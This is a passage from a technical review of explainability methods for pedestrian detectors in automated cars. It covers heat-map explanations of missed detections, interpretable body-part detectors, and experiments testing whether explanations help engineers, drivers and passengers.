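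In their table, INCX was between 6 and 161 times as fast as D-RISE across 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and more than 100 times as fast in only one, although they describe it as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases. INCX took between 1.06 and 38.84 s, apparently per frame, and D-RISE between 40 and 277 s. Even 1.06 s is too slow for a camera that delivers ten images a second, and it would use up most of the 1.4 s in the earlier example of the woman on the road.

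The maps were mostly close to maps newly computed with D-RISE, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. But in one combination, the deletion score was nearly four times as bad.

INCX assumes that the object is rigid and doesn't rotate. This is reasonable for a car seen from behind, but pedestrians swing their legs and turn round. It also assumes that the detector keeps relying on the same parts of the object. If the detector switched from relying on a man's body to relying on his shadow, the old map would still move with his body. The check on the hottest pixels might reveal the change, but only if the body alone no longer produced a detection.

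### When there is no box to explain

INCX and the audit both need an object that the detector has already found. Of the 6,000 annotated pedestrians in each collection, 1,614 in PIE (27%) and 1,253 in JAAD (21%) had no matching detection, so Florez-Zela could not include them. Some of these people may have had a badly placed box, but the group also includes everyone the detector missed completely, and those misses are what a safety engineer most wants to understand.

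Florez-Zela also set the audit's confidence threshold extremely low, at 0.001, to include weak detections. A third of the matched people in PIE scored below 0.284. At that threshold, the detector would have missed about 3,080 of the 6,000, or just over half. The samples include people only 30 pixels tall, so these rates aren't comparable with benchmark results. But they show that many people missed at a higher threshold still have a low-confidence box, which D-RISE can explain if the engineer lowers the threshold.

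When the detector doesn't produce even a low-confidence box for a person, Petsiuk and colleagues suggest giving D-RISE the true box as its target. Some masked copies of the image may then produce a box in roughly the right place, and the map shows which parts of the image those copies tended to leave visible. In their example, the detector missed a backpack but the map highlighted its straps. They infer that the network had recognised the straps and lost the object at a later step. They suggest that a blank map means the network never learned the necessary features.

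This is a sensible starting point, but a blank map tells an engineer very little about why the detector missed a person. If all six responses in the four-cell example were zero, every cell would be zero too, whether the cause was darkness, an unusual posture or a reflective vest. The deletion test can't check these maps either, because the response to a missed person is close to zero from the start, so almost any map gets a nearly perfect score.

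In *DExT*, Padmanabhan and colleagues take the network's output box nearest to the missed object, even if the detector rejected it, and explain that box with gradients. In one example, SSD512 missed a person near a boat. The nearest box had "background" as its most likely class and "person" second. The heat covered the whole person and part of the boat, roughly as it would for a successful detection. The team suggests that the person's features were "not prominent" there, but the map alone doesn't establish that. In another example, EfficientDet-D0 gave a motorcycle a score of 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5. The map highlights the fuel tank and the throttle but doesn't show why the score wasn't higher. These are single images, and the team did not test whether the explanations were right.

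Kuroki and Yamasaki propose a heat map that is easier to test. Its Shapley values can be negative, so it also marks regions that count against a detection. If it marked the reflective strips on a road worker's jacket as such a region, an engineer could paint them out of the image and run the detector again. If the detector then found the worker, the explanation would have passed the test. Kuroki and Yamasaki report correcting some detections this way, though not specifically detections of pedestrians whom a car had missed.

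An engineer can also trace a missed pedestrian to the step in the detector that failed, without using a heat map. The detector may never have proposed a box around the person, for example, or it may have proposed one and labelled it background. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, distinguish five such mechanisms and count how often each one causes a miss in Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Engineers can use these counts to decide which component to work on, but the counts don't show what about the person caused the miss. The mix of mechanisms also differed significantly between benchmark photographs and images from robots, so a carmaker would have to diagnose misses on recordings from its own cars.

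## Detectors designed to be interpretable

Engineers can build a detector in which at least one intermediate step has a meaning that people can check, instead of explaining a finished network with heat maps. Feifel develops two such detectors in his thesis, both of which compare small regions of an image with learned patterns. One uses patterns for the centre of a pedestrian, and the other uses patterns for a head, a torso, an arm and a leg.

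### Four prototypes

Both detectors build on an ordinary detector, which serves as the baseline. It divides the image into a fine grid and computes a feature vector, a long list of numbers that people can't interpret, for each cell. It then uses these vectors to predict the centre of each pedestrian and the size of the box around them.

The prototype-based detector borrows its idea from a network that identifies bird species by comparing patches of a photograph with typical patches for each species. It learns four prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as the feature vectors. For every cell, it calculates the squared distance between the cell's vector *z* and each prototype *p*:

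d = (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + …

It then converts the four distances into a confidence score. The intended explanation of a detection is that the cell's features are close to those of a typical pedestrian centre.

That explanation makes sense only if pedestrians lie near the prototypes and everything else lies farther away. Feifel therefore adds terms to the training loss, the number that training minimizes. One term pulls each pedestrian centre towards its nearest prototype, which concentrates the class. Another pushes background cells away from the prototypes, which separates the classes. A third stops the network from using only one of its four prototypes.

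He tested this detector with one backbone on Cityscapes, the photographs that CityPersons annotates. The log-average miss rate fell from 2.2% to 0.9% for clearly visible people within 24 m, but rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for those 24 to 48 m away. Very roughly, that is five fewer misses among 416 nearby people and 12 more among 662 distant ones.

The explanation is weaker than it sounds. When Feifel displays the five pedestrians closest to each prototype, he finds it hard to tell what distinguishes one prototype from another. In his plots, pedestrians and background both lie at distances of about 2.42 to 2.44 from the prototypes, so a pedestrian is at most about 1% closer than background is. A later step magnifies these differences enough to separate the two groups. More generally, a prototype network can treat prototypes as similar even when they look different to a person, as *Birds look like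 cars* (2025) mentions in its survey of designs.

### A vector for each body part

The concept-based detector has one learned vector for each of the four body parts. Its training images carry labels showing which pixels belong to which part, so people decide in advance what each vector stands for. A cell's distance *d* from the head vector, for example, determines the probability that it shows a head:

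probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g = β × (m − d) / s + η

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and spread of the distances to that vector, and the network learns β and η. The probability is exactly 50% at the critical distance, m + ηs/β. (The formula in the thesis subtracts the mean instead of adding it, apparently by mistake.)

If *m* is 1.1, *s* is 0.3, β is 4 and η is −8, the critical distance is 0.5. The probability that a cell shows a head is 98% at a distance of 0.2 and 2% at 0.8.

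The training loss again draws every cell labelled "head" towards the head vector and pushes away cells that show other parts or the background, mainly those near the critical distance. It gives separation from the background 100 times the weight of separation between parts. This is sensible because mistaking an arm for a torso matters much less than mistaking a wall for a person.

### A man behind a parked car

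For example, a man might be standing behind a parked car with only his head, torso and one arm visible. The cells on his face are close to the head vector, so the detector labels them as head. It uses the same method to label his torso and arm. The cells where his legs would be show the car's paintwork and are far from all four vectors. The result is a map of the man's upper half, which an engineer can compare with the photograph.

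But the detector relies on a parallel branch, not this map, to find him. That branch uses the same feature vectors to predict his centre, which is behind the bonnet, and to draw a box around his whole body. The outputs of the two branches are combined only at the end, where a rule deletes any box that contains no body part. Like SMIRK's filter, this rule can remove a detection but not add one, so if the man's centre scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.4, he gets no box, even though the detector has labelled his head and torso correctly.

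An engineer could still learn something from the map:

| Body parts found | Box | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Head, torso, arm | None | The features contain evidence of a person, so the fault is probably in the box branch |
| None | None | The features themselves may be inadequate, for reasons the map does not show |
| None | Found, then deleted | The rule caused the miss |
| Head, torso, arm | Kept | The two branches agree, though the box may not depend on the parts |

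In the first case, the engineer could add training images of people with hidden hips, or write a rule that slows the car when the detector finds a head and torso but draws no box. This is more useful than a heat map that can only explain a box the detector has drawn. Feifel acknowledges that nothing in the network assembles a person from the parts, and leaves this for future work. His published scores for the concept-based detector also cover only clearly visible people, so they don't show how well it detects people like this man.

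*V2F-Net* (2021) links body parts more closely to the bounding box. It first detects the visible region of a pedestrian, then estimates the full body from features that are also trained to indicate which of five body parts are in view. It was designed to detect partly hidden pedestrians more accurately, not to explain its detections.

### What the body parts cost

Feifel compares the concept-based detector with a second baseline that also labels body parts but has no part vectors, to isolate the effect of the vectors. He trained and tested both detectors on SynPeDS, a set of synthetic street images. The images come from KI Absicherung ("AI safeguarding"), a government-funded German consortium project that tried to develop a SOTIF-based safety argument for pedestrian detection.

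| Log-average miss rate, clearly visible people (%) | Within 24 m | 24–48 m |
|---|---|---|
| MDLA, baseline with body parts | 3.76 | 3.29 |
| MDLA, concept-based | 3.45 | 3.18 |
| HRNet, baseline with body parts | 4.69 | 3.22 |
| HRNet, concept-based | 4.68 | 3.24 |

The concept-based detector does better on every measure only with MDLA, although the thesis claims this in general. With HRNet the scores are almost identical, and the concept-based detector does slightly worse when only "ghosts" count as false detections.

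The two detectors differed by only a handful of missed people. When Feifel allowed one false detection per image, the concept-based detector missed 40 of the 2,083 nearby people (1.92%) and the baseline missed 36 (1.73%). When he allowed one false detection per ten images, the concept-based detector missed 43 and the baseline missed 47. For people farther away, the concept-based detector did worse under both limits. With one false detection per image, it missed about 30 of 2,207 people, and the baseline missed about 20.

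The loss in performance is larger when the comparison includes the original baseline, which doesn't label body parts. On Cityscapes, adding the body-part branch raised the miss rate for nearby people with all four backbones, from 1.0% to 2.7% with HRNet and from 3.9% to 8.9% in the worst case. Feifel attributes this to more boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place, and the ghost-only score improved with three of the four backbones. Some of these errors may be harmless on the road, but comparing the concept-based detector only with the second baseline leaves out the increase in miss rate. The thesis gives no result for a concept-based detector trained on labelled real photographs, so the full loss in performance on real streets is unknown.

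### Well-separated clusters

Feifel proposes assurance metrics, which measure a property that is supposed to make the network safer, rather than counting its detections. One such metric is the overlap between the body parts the network labels and the true ones. With MDLA on the synthetic images, the overlap was 91% for nearby people and 68% for those farther away, about the same as for the second baseline.

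The other main metric, cluster quality, measures concentration and separation together:

quality = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

In the strictest version, 99% of a body part's features lie within distance *a* of its vector, and 99% of the background features lie beyond distance *b*. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the quality score is 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means the two groups overlap. Looser versions use 95% or 50% of the features.

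| Share of features counted | Baseline with body parts | Concept-based |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.19 | 0.91 |
| 95% | −0.03 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The concept-based detector does far better, and plots of the distances also show this difference. But at least one of its three scores must come from a calculation other than the one defined. Counting only the best half of the features makes *a* smaller and *b* larger, which can only raise the score, yet it falls from 0.91 to 0.85. The silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of clustering, rose less, from 0.10 to 0.29, and its maximum is also 1.

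Feifel also reports a statistical test in which body-part features were significantly closer to their vectors than background features were. This result was almost certain, because the test included only features the detector had labelled correctly, and the detector labels features by their distance to these vectors.

On the synthetic images, cluster quality rose from −0.19 to 0.91, but the miss rate hardly changed. An assessor who saw only the cluster scores would think the detector much safer than its miss rate indicates. Feifel also checked robustness by altering the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the images. Cluster quality fell by at most 0.11, but he doesn't report how many more people the detector missed.

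### From synthetic streets to real ones

A clear structure might help more on unfamiliar images, because a synthetic arm and a real arm should both end up near the arm vector. To test this, Feifel trained detectors on labelled synthetic images from SynPeDS and tried them on real photographs from Cityscapes. He then adapted the concept-based detector to the real photographs without using their training labels. A frozen copy of the network labelled the photographs, and he trained a second copy on the high-confidence labels and the synthetic images. The final detector used a running average of the second copy's weights.

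| Training | Miss rate within 24 m (%) | Miss rate at 24–48 m (%) | Body-part overlap within 24 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with body parts, synthetic only | 19.8 | 25.8 | 48 |
| Concept-based, synthetic only | 17.4 | 25.7 | 60 |
| Concept-based, adapted to real images | 8.3 | 14.8 | 67 |
| Baseline with body parts, labelled real images | 3.0 | 5.7 | 75 |

The first two rows are the fairest test of the structure. It greatly improved the labelling of body parts, but it reduced misses only slightly for nearby pedestrians and hardly at all for those farther away. Adaptation then roughly halved the misses. Feifel didn't adapt the baseline in the same way, so this last improvement may come from the extra training rather than from the body-part vectors. The method also still needed some labelled real images, which he used to choose the best version of the network.

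Even after adaptation, the detector's miss rate is more than two and a half times that of a detector trained on labelled real images. Adaptation could also make real people harder to recognise if the synthetic images didn't prepare the network for them. If the frozen copy gives a body part a probability below 0.4, the training treats the part as background and pushes its features away from the part's vector.

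In one encouraging example, the adapted detector found the pedestrian whom another detector had missed in the speckled street photograph.

### Does the decision depend on the parts?

Labelled body parts would let an assessor set requirements for an intermediate step, such as labelling the head and torso of every clearly visible person within 24 m, and count the failures. For the prototype-based detector, Feifel instead lists requirements including an explicit structure for the feature vectors and confidence scores that come from interpretable reasoning. Engineers can trace these requirements to particular pieces of code, as aviation software standards specify, but a detector could meet all of them and still miss someone on a crossing.

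The approach first appeared in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, by Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021). Two of the three worked for the carmaker Stellantis, so at least one manufacturer was interested in the approach. The paper gives only qualitative evidence that the network's feature vectors met the requirements.

A detector can also give a meaningful label that its decision doesn't depend on. *Birds look like cars* describes concept bottleneck models, in which the network first predicts concepts and then computes its answer from them. A user can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. The concept-based pedestrian detector has no such bottleneck, because its box branch bypasses the body parts. An engineer could test whether the box still depends on the head label by shifting the features on a person's head away from the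 head vector and checking whether the box disappears. If the box stayed, the label would be a poor explanation of the detection.

Concept bottlenecks don't by themselves stop a detector from missing people. *Object Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) notes that research on these models has largely neglected individual objects. Its method finds objects first and then describes them with concepts, so a pedestrian missed in the first step gets no concepts. *PIEDet* (2026) instead builds prototypes into the classification step of a general object detector, so the class the detector reports depends on them. But people would still need to be able to tell what each prototype represents.

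A detector that labels heads correctly on the kinds of people it was trained on may not do so on other kinds. Feifel's training leaves out sitting people because their resemblance to standing pedestrians could confuse the network. The detector might still recognise a wheelchair user's head and torso, but this needs to be tested with wheelchair users.

### Looking for body parts in a finished network

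Engineers can also look for body parts in networks that were not designed to be interpretable. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) fitted a very simple model that uses the output of one layer of a trained network to predict which pixels show a leg, an arm, a foot, a hand or an eye. If such a simple model succeeds, the layer must already contain the information in an accessible form. The model's weights form a vector for the body part, much like the vectors in the concept-based detector, but the original network stays unchanged. Schwalbe was working at the car-parts maker Continental, and KI Absicherung partly funded the work.

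Schwalbe examined two image classifiers and one object detector, Mask R-CNN, on everyday photographs. The body parts were easiest to find in Mask R-CNN, and hands and feet were hard to find in the smaller networks. The vectors for hand and arm were similar, as were those for foot and leg, while the vector for eye differed most from the rest. An assessor could treat an unexpected relation, such as similar vectors for leg and eye, as a warning sign.

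She also checked whether the networks represent body parts differently in people of different sizes, which could make them worse at recognising people at some distances. She found no bias beyond what her measure would produce anyway, since it penalises errors on small objects more heavily. But she left out people shorter than about a fifth of the image's height, or 80 pixels in the images she gave Mask R-CNN, so the result doesn't cover the small figures that detectors miss most often.

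This work supports the idea that ordinary networks represent body parts, but it does not replicate Feifel's detectors or their miss rates. It also leaves the same gap, since a network may contain information about legs without using it to find pedestrians. Schwalbe points to an existing method for testing this, which measures how much the output changes when the features shift slightly in the direction of a concept's vector. The method works with concepts that describe a whole image, and she left extending it to maps of body parts for later work. Her later doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), is about such analysis.

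## Experiments with people who are shown explanations

A faithful explanation is useful only if the person who gets it learns something or acts differently. Researchers test this by showing explanations to people and measuring one or more of four outcomes. Many studies treat a good result on one outcome as if it were a good result on the others.

| Outcome | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| People like the explanation | Ratings, or a choice between two explanations |
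| People trust the system | A questionnaire |
| People can predict the system's errors | Guesses about new images, compared with what the network did |
| People act more safely | Faults that engineers find and repair, or how well drivers brake and steer |

Only two of the outcomes measured in these experiments bear directly on safety: whether people can predict the detector's mistakes and whether drivers brake in time. An engineer who can predict that a detector will miss people in dark coats can add images of such people to the training data. A driver who brakes in time avoids hitting the pedestrian, regardless of what the driver thought of the display.

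*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which a program judged whether reviews were fake. Highlighting words in a review as an explanation made people trust the program's verdict more, even when the words were random. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites Huegli and colleagues (2025) as evidence that a detector's mistakes can make people perform worse without lowering their trust in it.

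People's predictions of what a detector will do also need careful scoring. If a detector misses 5 of 100 pedestrians, someone who predicts a detection every time is right 95% of the time but predicts none of the misses. A useful experiment would therefore report what share of the misses people predicted and how often they predicted a miss that didn't happen.

### Predicting what a classifier will report

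In the 2020 study, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict an image classifier's output. The team had deliberately trained the classifier to less than its best possible performance so that there would be weaknesses to discover.

Each participant saw 14 new photographs, one at a time, and predicted whether the network would report a cat (in seven of them) or a horse (in the other seven). To help them, the screen showed 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six correct reports, three misses and three false reports. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for these 12 examples. Nobody saw heat maps for the new photographs. Everyone received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

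Participants who saw heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer across 14 photographs. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have been right 71% of the time because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, but participants had no way of knowing this.

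The heat maps didn't make people more confident in their predictions. Showing people the network's scores for its ten most likely labels didn't significantly change their accuracy either.

Participants were much worse at predicting the network's errors than its correct results. Across both groups, they predicted correctly for 79.4% of the photographs that the network got right, 46.9% of its false reports and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in only 43%.

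The paper's conclusion gives different figures, 49.2% for false reports and 43.8% for misses. The two sets can't both describe all the participants. The lower set fits the average for everyone, while the higher set would fit the group with heat maps. If so, the maps raised the share of misses that people predicted from about 30% to 44%, and hardly changed their predictions for photographs the network got right. That would be the study's most important result for safety, but Alqaraawi and colleagues don't claim it, and they warn that their design supports no conclusions about particular types of error. The 14 photographs also included only four misses.

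The maps had two weaknesses that would matter for pedestrian detection. They usually highlighted very little in the examples the network had missed, like the blank maps for missed pedestrians described earlier. They also changed what people looked for. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of those named by the group with maps were things a heat map could mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% in the other group. A heat map can't mark poor contrast or dim light, because these affect the whole image. An engineer who relied on maps might therefore study a pedestrian's legs when the network had missed the pedestrian because of dim light.

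### Which heat maps people prefer

In the DExT study, Padmanabhan and colleagues showed people explanations of an actual detector's output, but measured only which explanations they preferred. The 52 participants included researchers, students, engineers and office secretaries. In each of seven questions, participants saw two heat maps of the same detection and rated one against the other. The maps were labelled "Robot A" and "Robot B" to hide which methods had produced them. The team then ranked the methods with the Elo system, which is used in chess to rate players from their game results.

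The preferences can be compared with the results of the team's own deletion and insertion tests.

| Detector | Method people preferred | Best method on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | Smoothed guided backpropagation | Smoothed guided backpropagation |
| EfficientDet-D0 | Smoothed guided backpropagation | Smoothed integrated gradients |
| Faster R-CNN | Smoothed integrated gradients | Plain guided backpropagation |

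People's preferences and the test results agree for only one detector. For Faster R-CNN, the method people liked best came third of four on the tests. People generally preferred the smoothed maps, perhaps because they look cleaner. Padmanabhan and colleagues call their overall winner's explanations more "trustworthy", but nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to trust a detection.

Participants also answered three questions about how to show the explanations for all the objects in an image at once. They chose outlines drawn around the important pixels in 89 of 156 answers, or 57%. (The paper describes these as 89 users, but only 52 people took part.) In 18 answers they rejected every option, mostly for images with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones. A busy pedestrian crossing easily has that many, so an engineer would probably have to look at the explanations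 one person at a time.

### Engineers looking for faults

A direct test of whether explanations help engineers find faults would be simple to design. Researchers would take a pedestrian detector with known faults, give some engineers explanations and others only the images and boxes, and count the faults each group found. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public, although one could have been published somewhere less obvious or run privately by a carmaker.

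*Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to pedestrian detection, though it used detectors of household objects. Participants walked around a real room wearing a headset that laid the detector's heat map over what they saw. They looked for weaknesses in detectors that had to find a television remote on a cluttered desk, or tins of beans and salt in a pantry.

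In a first trial, six people with experience of machine learning described what they noticed. One saw at once which objects the detector might mistake for a remote. Another thought the researchers had hung up a poster to trick the detector, then realised that the detector had made an ordinary mistake. One participant trusted the detector more after learning why it failed, while another trusted it less after seeing it react to things in the background. Either change could be justified, depending on what the person believed beforehand.

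In a second trial, 16 other people compared the headset's live maps with ordinary heat maps on recorded images. They found the live maps more engaging but more work, with an average workload score of 8.0 against 6.2. Usability and trust didn't differ significantly. Stanescu and colleagues report that participants clearly preferred the live maps, but neither preference nor workload shows whether those maps helped people understand the detector better.

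In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), researchers deliberately added faults to AI systems. Developers using explanation tools had difficulty finding the faults, although the examples weren't particularly complex. The tools were meant to give a general understanding of a model, not to help debug it, so a specialised tool might do better. The paper also warns that developers may use explanations merely to support what they already believe.

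*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) comes closer to the right design, though for a different kind of software. Its 21 participants each worked through four real faults in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They were given an automatic diagnosis for two of the faults but not for the other two. The researchers recorded whether each person chose the correct repair, how confident they were and how long they said it took. A carmaker could use the same design with cases where its detector missed a pedestrian.

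### How people judge a detector's misses

Assessors also have to decide how bad a detector's mistakes are. Müller studied this with a person detector for automatic trains. In the first of three experiments, 33 members of the public watched 48 sequences of ten images and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Red highlights showed the people the AI had supposedly detected, but there was no real AI, and Müller placed the highlights by hand to control which mistakes appeared.

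Perfect detection received an average rating of 95 points. The average fell to 66 when the detector missed someone who was hard to see, and to 54 when it missed someone in plain sight.

The position of the missed person affected the ratings most. When the AI missed someone who was hard to see, the rating averaged 36 if the person was on the tracks close to the train, and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. Yet the instructions had explained that the AI couldn't judge danger and only had to detect people. Müller warns that safety audits should allow for this mismatch between what an AI is supposed to do and what people expect of it.

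The participants' instinct is sensible for a car and resembles the danger-weighted scores that some benchmark researchers propose. However, each assessor would apply their own unstated weights, so a detector could get a poor rating because its test scenes happened to be dangerous, even if it missed no more people than other detectors.

Participants were also poor at judging how long a miss lasted. They were more lenient when the AI missed someone in only two of the ten images, but they rated it about as badly for missing a person in three images as for missing one in all ten (55.5 and 57.8 points). A train or car would often still have time to brake for a person missed in three images, but not for one missed in all ten. Ratings also depended on whether participants were asked about the whole sequence or about each image. When the AI missed people in plain sight, they gave the sequence as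 a whole 54 points, although their ratings of its individual images averaged 69. An assessor who counted the misses and measured how long each one lasted would avoid both problems.

### Displays for drivers and remote staff

A driver has less time than an assessor to interpret an explanation. In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) argues that a heat map would hardly be clear enough for a driver to respond to immediately. Researchers have therefore tested simpler displays with operators, showing how uncertain the system is or which people it has detected.

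In *A transparency paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) summarise two 2019 experiments by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues on displays of uncertainty. (This is A. Kunze, not the Lars Kunze who co-wrote the Oxford passenger study below.) In one experiment, an animated heartbeat showed the operator several levels of uncertainty. This helped operators match their trust to the system and made them more aware of the traffic situation. In the other, the display worked at the edge of the operator's vision, so that they didn't have to keep looking between the road and the instruments. It reduced their workload and helped them drive better when they took control back from the car.

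The takeover result is the best evidence in this area because it concerns what people did. But the summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much safer the takeovers were.

Between 2020 and 2022, Colley and colleagues tested displays of the car's surroundings. They used augmented reality to draw markings over the view of the road in videos of automated drives. One version marked the pedestrians that the system had detected and showed what it predicted they would do. According to Omeiza and colleagues, studies in this line of work measured trust, awareness of the situation and mental load. Awareness is the closest of these to safety, since a driver who has noticed a pedestrian can brake for them, though the driver may still not do so.

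Neither kind of display works well when the detector misses a pedestrian completely. The heartbeat display speeds up when a confidence score is low, but a missed pedestrian has no score. Markings on detected pedestrians are more useful, because a driver can notice that someone on the road is unmarked. This works only if the driver is watching the road, and the operator in Tempe was looking at her phone.

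Markings could even make a miss harder to notice. Müller cites an earlier experiment in which people searched for faults with an AI's help. When the AI missed a fault and also highlighted a harmless area, they performed worse than the separate effects of the two mistakes would suggest. A false box around a signpost might likewise draw a driver's eyes away from an unmarked child. This result may not carry over to driving, but a test of such displays would need to include both mistakes at once.

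Drivers also don't always adjust their trust when conditions get worse. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, review an experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues in which fog did not significantly affect drivers' trust in automated driving. They also cite Ayoub and colleagues (2021), who found that drivers adjusted their trust quickly once the car clearly showed its limits.

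Training before the drive may therefore help more than a display during it. In an experiment by Payre and colleagues (2017), described in the same review, drivers who had trained with an automated driving system reacted faster in emergencies than untrained drivers, and their trust matched the system better. The training covered general use of the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lesson about a detector's weak spots, such as unlit roads or reflective clothing, would have the same effect.

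Remote staff may be able to study a stationary car's camera images for longer than a driver can in an emergency. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that knowing a perception system's weaknesses could help remote staff recognise when to take control, but they support this with the heartbeat experiment, which was about a display for drivers. Experiments that give remote staff explanations of detections and measure whether they intervene correctly are hard to find.

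### Thirty-nine passengers in virtual reality

Passengers of a self-driving car don't have to do anything, so researchers mostly ask them how they feel. In the Oxford study, Omeiza and colleagues put 39 people in a driving seat with a virtual-reality headset. Each person took three simulated city rides of roughly four to five minutes, in varying order. During the rides, spoken explanations described what the car had detected and why it was stopping, moving or changing lanes.

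On one ride the explanations were vague, using "road user" for every pedestrian, "vehicle" for everything else that moved and "traffic sign" for every traffic light. On the other two rides they were specific, for example that the car was stopping because a cyclist had stopped in its lane. One of the 22 explanations on the second ride was wrong, describing another car as a van. On the third ride 12 of 24 were wrong. These errors included describing a pedestrian as a cyclist and a green light as switched off.

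After each ride, participants rated their feelings on a seven-point scale. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wanted to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

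Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. They felt no safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that were nearly always right. Omeiza and colleagues had expected the vague explanations to make people feel safer because they hid all the errors. Some people complained that the vague explanations were hard to understand, and one participant wanted to hear whether the light was red or green.

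Omeiza and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the errors didn't make passengers want to take over. The difference between the two rides with specific explanations wasn't statistically significant, but the wish to take over was significantly stronger on the ride with many errors than on the ride with vague explanations. In written comments, seven people mentioned wanting to take over after the ride with many errors, and two did after each of the other rides.

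The design limits what the study can show about pedestrian detection:

- All the errors were wrong labels. The car never failed to detect anyone, and it drove correctly throughout.
- The researchers edited the explanations and inserted the errors themselves, so the experiment didn't test what a real detector would have reported.
- Passengers couldn't intervene, so wanting to take over was only a feeling.
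- There was no silent ride, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none.

The two error rates are also far apart. One harmless mistake in 22 explanations is hardly noticeable, and the team calls the 50% rate unrealistic. Anxiety must start to rise somewhere between them, but the study can't show where.

### Who should hear about the errors

After the ride with many errors, one passenger wrote that they had wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to check that the car was making the right decisions. A safety driver should check in this way, but for a passenger it spoils the ride and makes nobody safer, because they can't do anything about a wrong decision.

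The eye-tracking data may also provide limited evidence that bad explanations made people watch the road. The researchers compared each passenger's gaze with that of a team member who had watched the lane and the relevant traffic throughout. In the reported averages, passengers' gaze was closest to the team member's on the ride with many errors. But the paper's discussion section states the opposite, and one person's gaze is a weak standard for comparison.

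In a robotaxi the conflict is easy to reduce, because the passenger and the remote operator are different people and can receive different information. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues similarly argue that a driver who may have to take over needs transparency for safety, while in a fully automated car transparency mainly supports trust and comfort. The fleet's staff and engineers could therefore get every detail, including errors that turned out to be harmless, while passengers get less.

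The driver of an assisted car has both roles. The driver may relax too much if the car doesn't report its errors, but may ignore the reports or switch the system off if it reports every van it misclassified as a car. A reasonable compromise would be to warn drivers only about errors that could change what they need to do. This is still difficult because wrong labels can be harmless, as in the simulator, or contribute to a death, as in Tempe.

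A real car also can't sort its errors in this way, because it has no way to check which of its reports are wrong. The Oxford team could check because the simulator recorded what was actually there. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will report a cyclist as confidently as if it were right. Its designers can choose only how specific its reports should be, and the term "road user" would hide this error because it covers both pedestrians and cyclists.

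An explanation given during a ride would not mention a pedestrian the car had missed, so a passenger could hear four minutes of accurate explanations and feel safe while the car failed to detect someone at the kerb. Omeiza and colleagues recommend giving people safety reports about the car's components as well as explanations during the ride, and name honesty and informed consent as principles. A passenger who can't take control can still decide whether to get in, and the detector's miss rate is more useful for that decision than any explanation given during the ride.

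## What engineers, assessors and regulators ask for

Most experiments on explanations recruited people who neither build nor approve cars. Interviews with people who do build them suggest that their most pressing problems arise earlier in development, when they have to state what a detector must achieve and describe the data it should learn from. Approval law also requires hardly any explanations from manufacturers, who must instead provide safety arguments, tests and records.

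### Once in a billion hours

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) is based on seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. The interviews took place between December 2021 and April 2022, and each lasted 90 minutes to two hours. The participants worked on driver assistance and automated driving, and included product owners, testers, network developers and safety engineers.

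Seventeen of the 19 talked about breaking requirements down, which means turning a goal for the whole car into requirements for its parts. One gave the example of a car that should collide with an object no more than once in a billion hours. No company can test that directly, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take three billion hours without a collision. Waymo's 354 million driverless kilometres come to about 12 million hours at an assumed average of 30 km/h, so the test would be about 250 times as long.

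Engineers therefore divide the goal among several components. One participant described running different algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss one person in 100, and their misses are independent, one person in 10,000 is missed by both. A team can test whether each detector meets the limit of one in 100. But if the lidar misses a tenth of the people the camera misses, perhaps because they are small and half hidden, one person in 1,000 is missed by both. Testing each detector separately would give the same results in either case, so the team also has to test them together.

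The breakdown gets harder closer to the network. Participants could often work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw the boxes in the training images. One wondered whether it would be enough to recognise 99% of the boxes, or to find everybody even if half the reports were false. Another didn't know how to define coverage for child pedestrians. The team could count the images of children by box size or by surrounding conditions, but neither count would show whether the images included enough different children.

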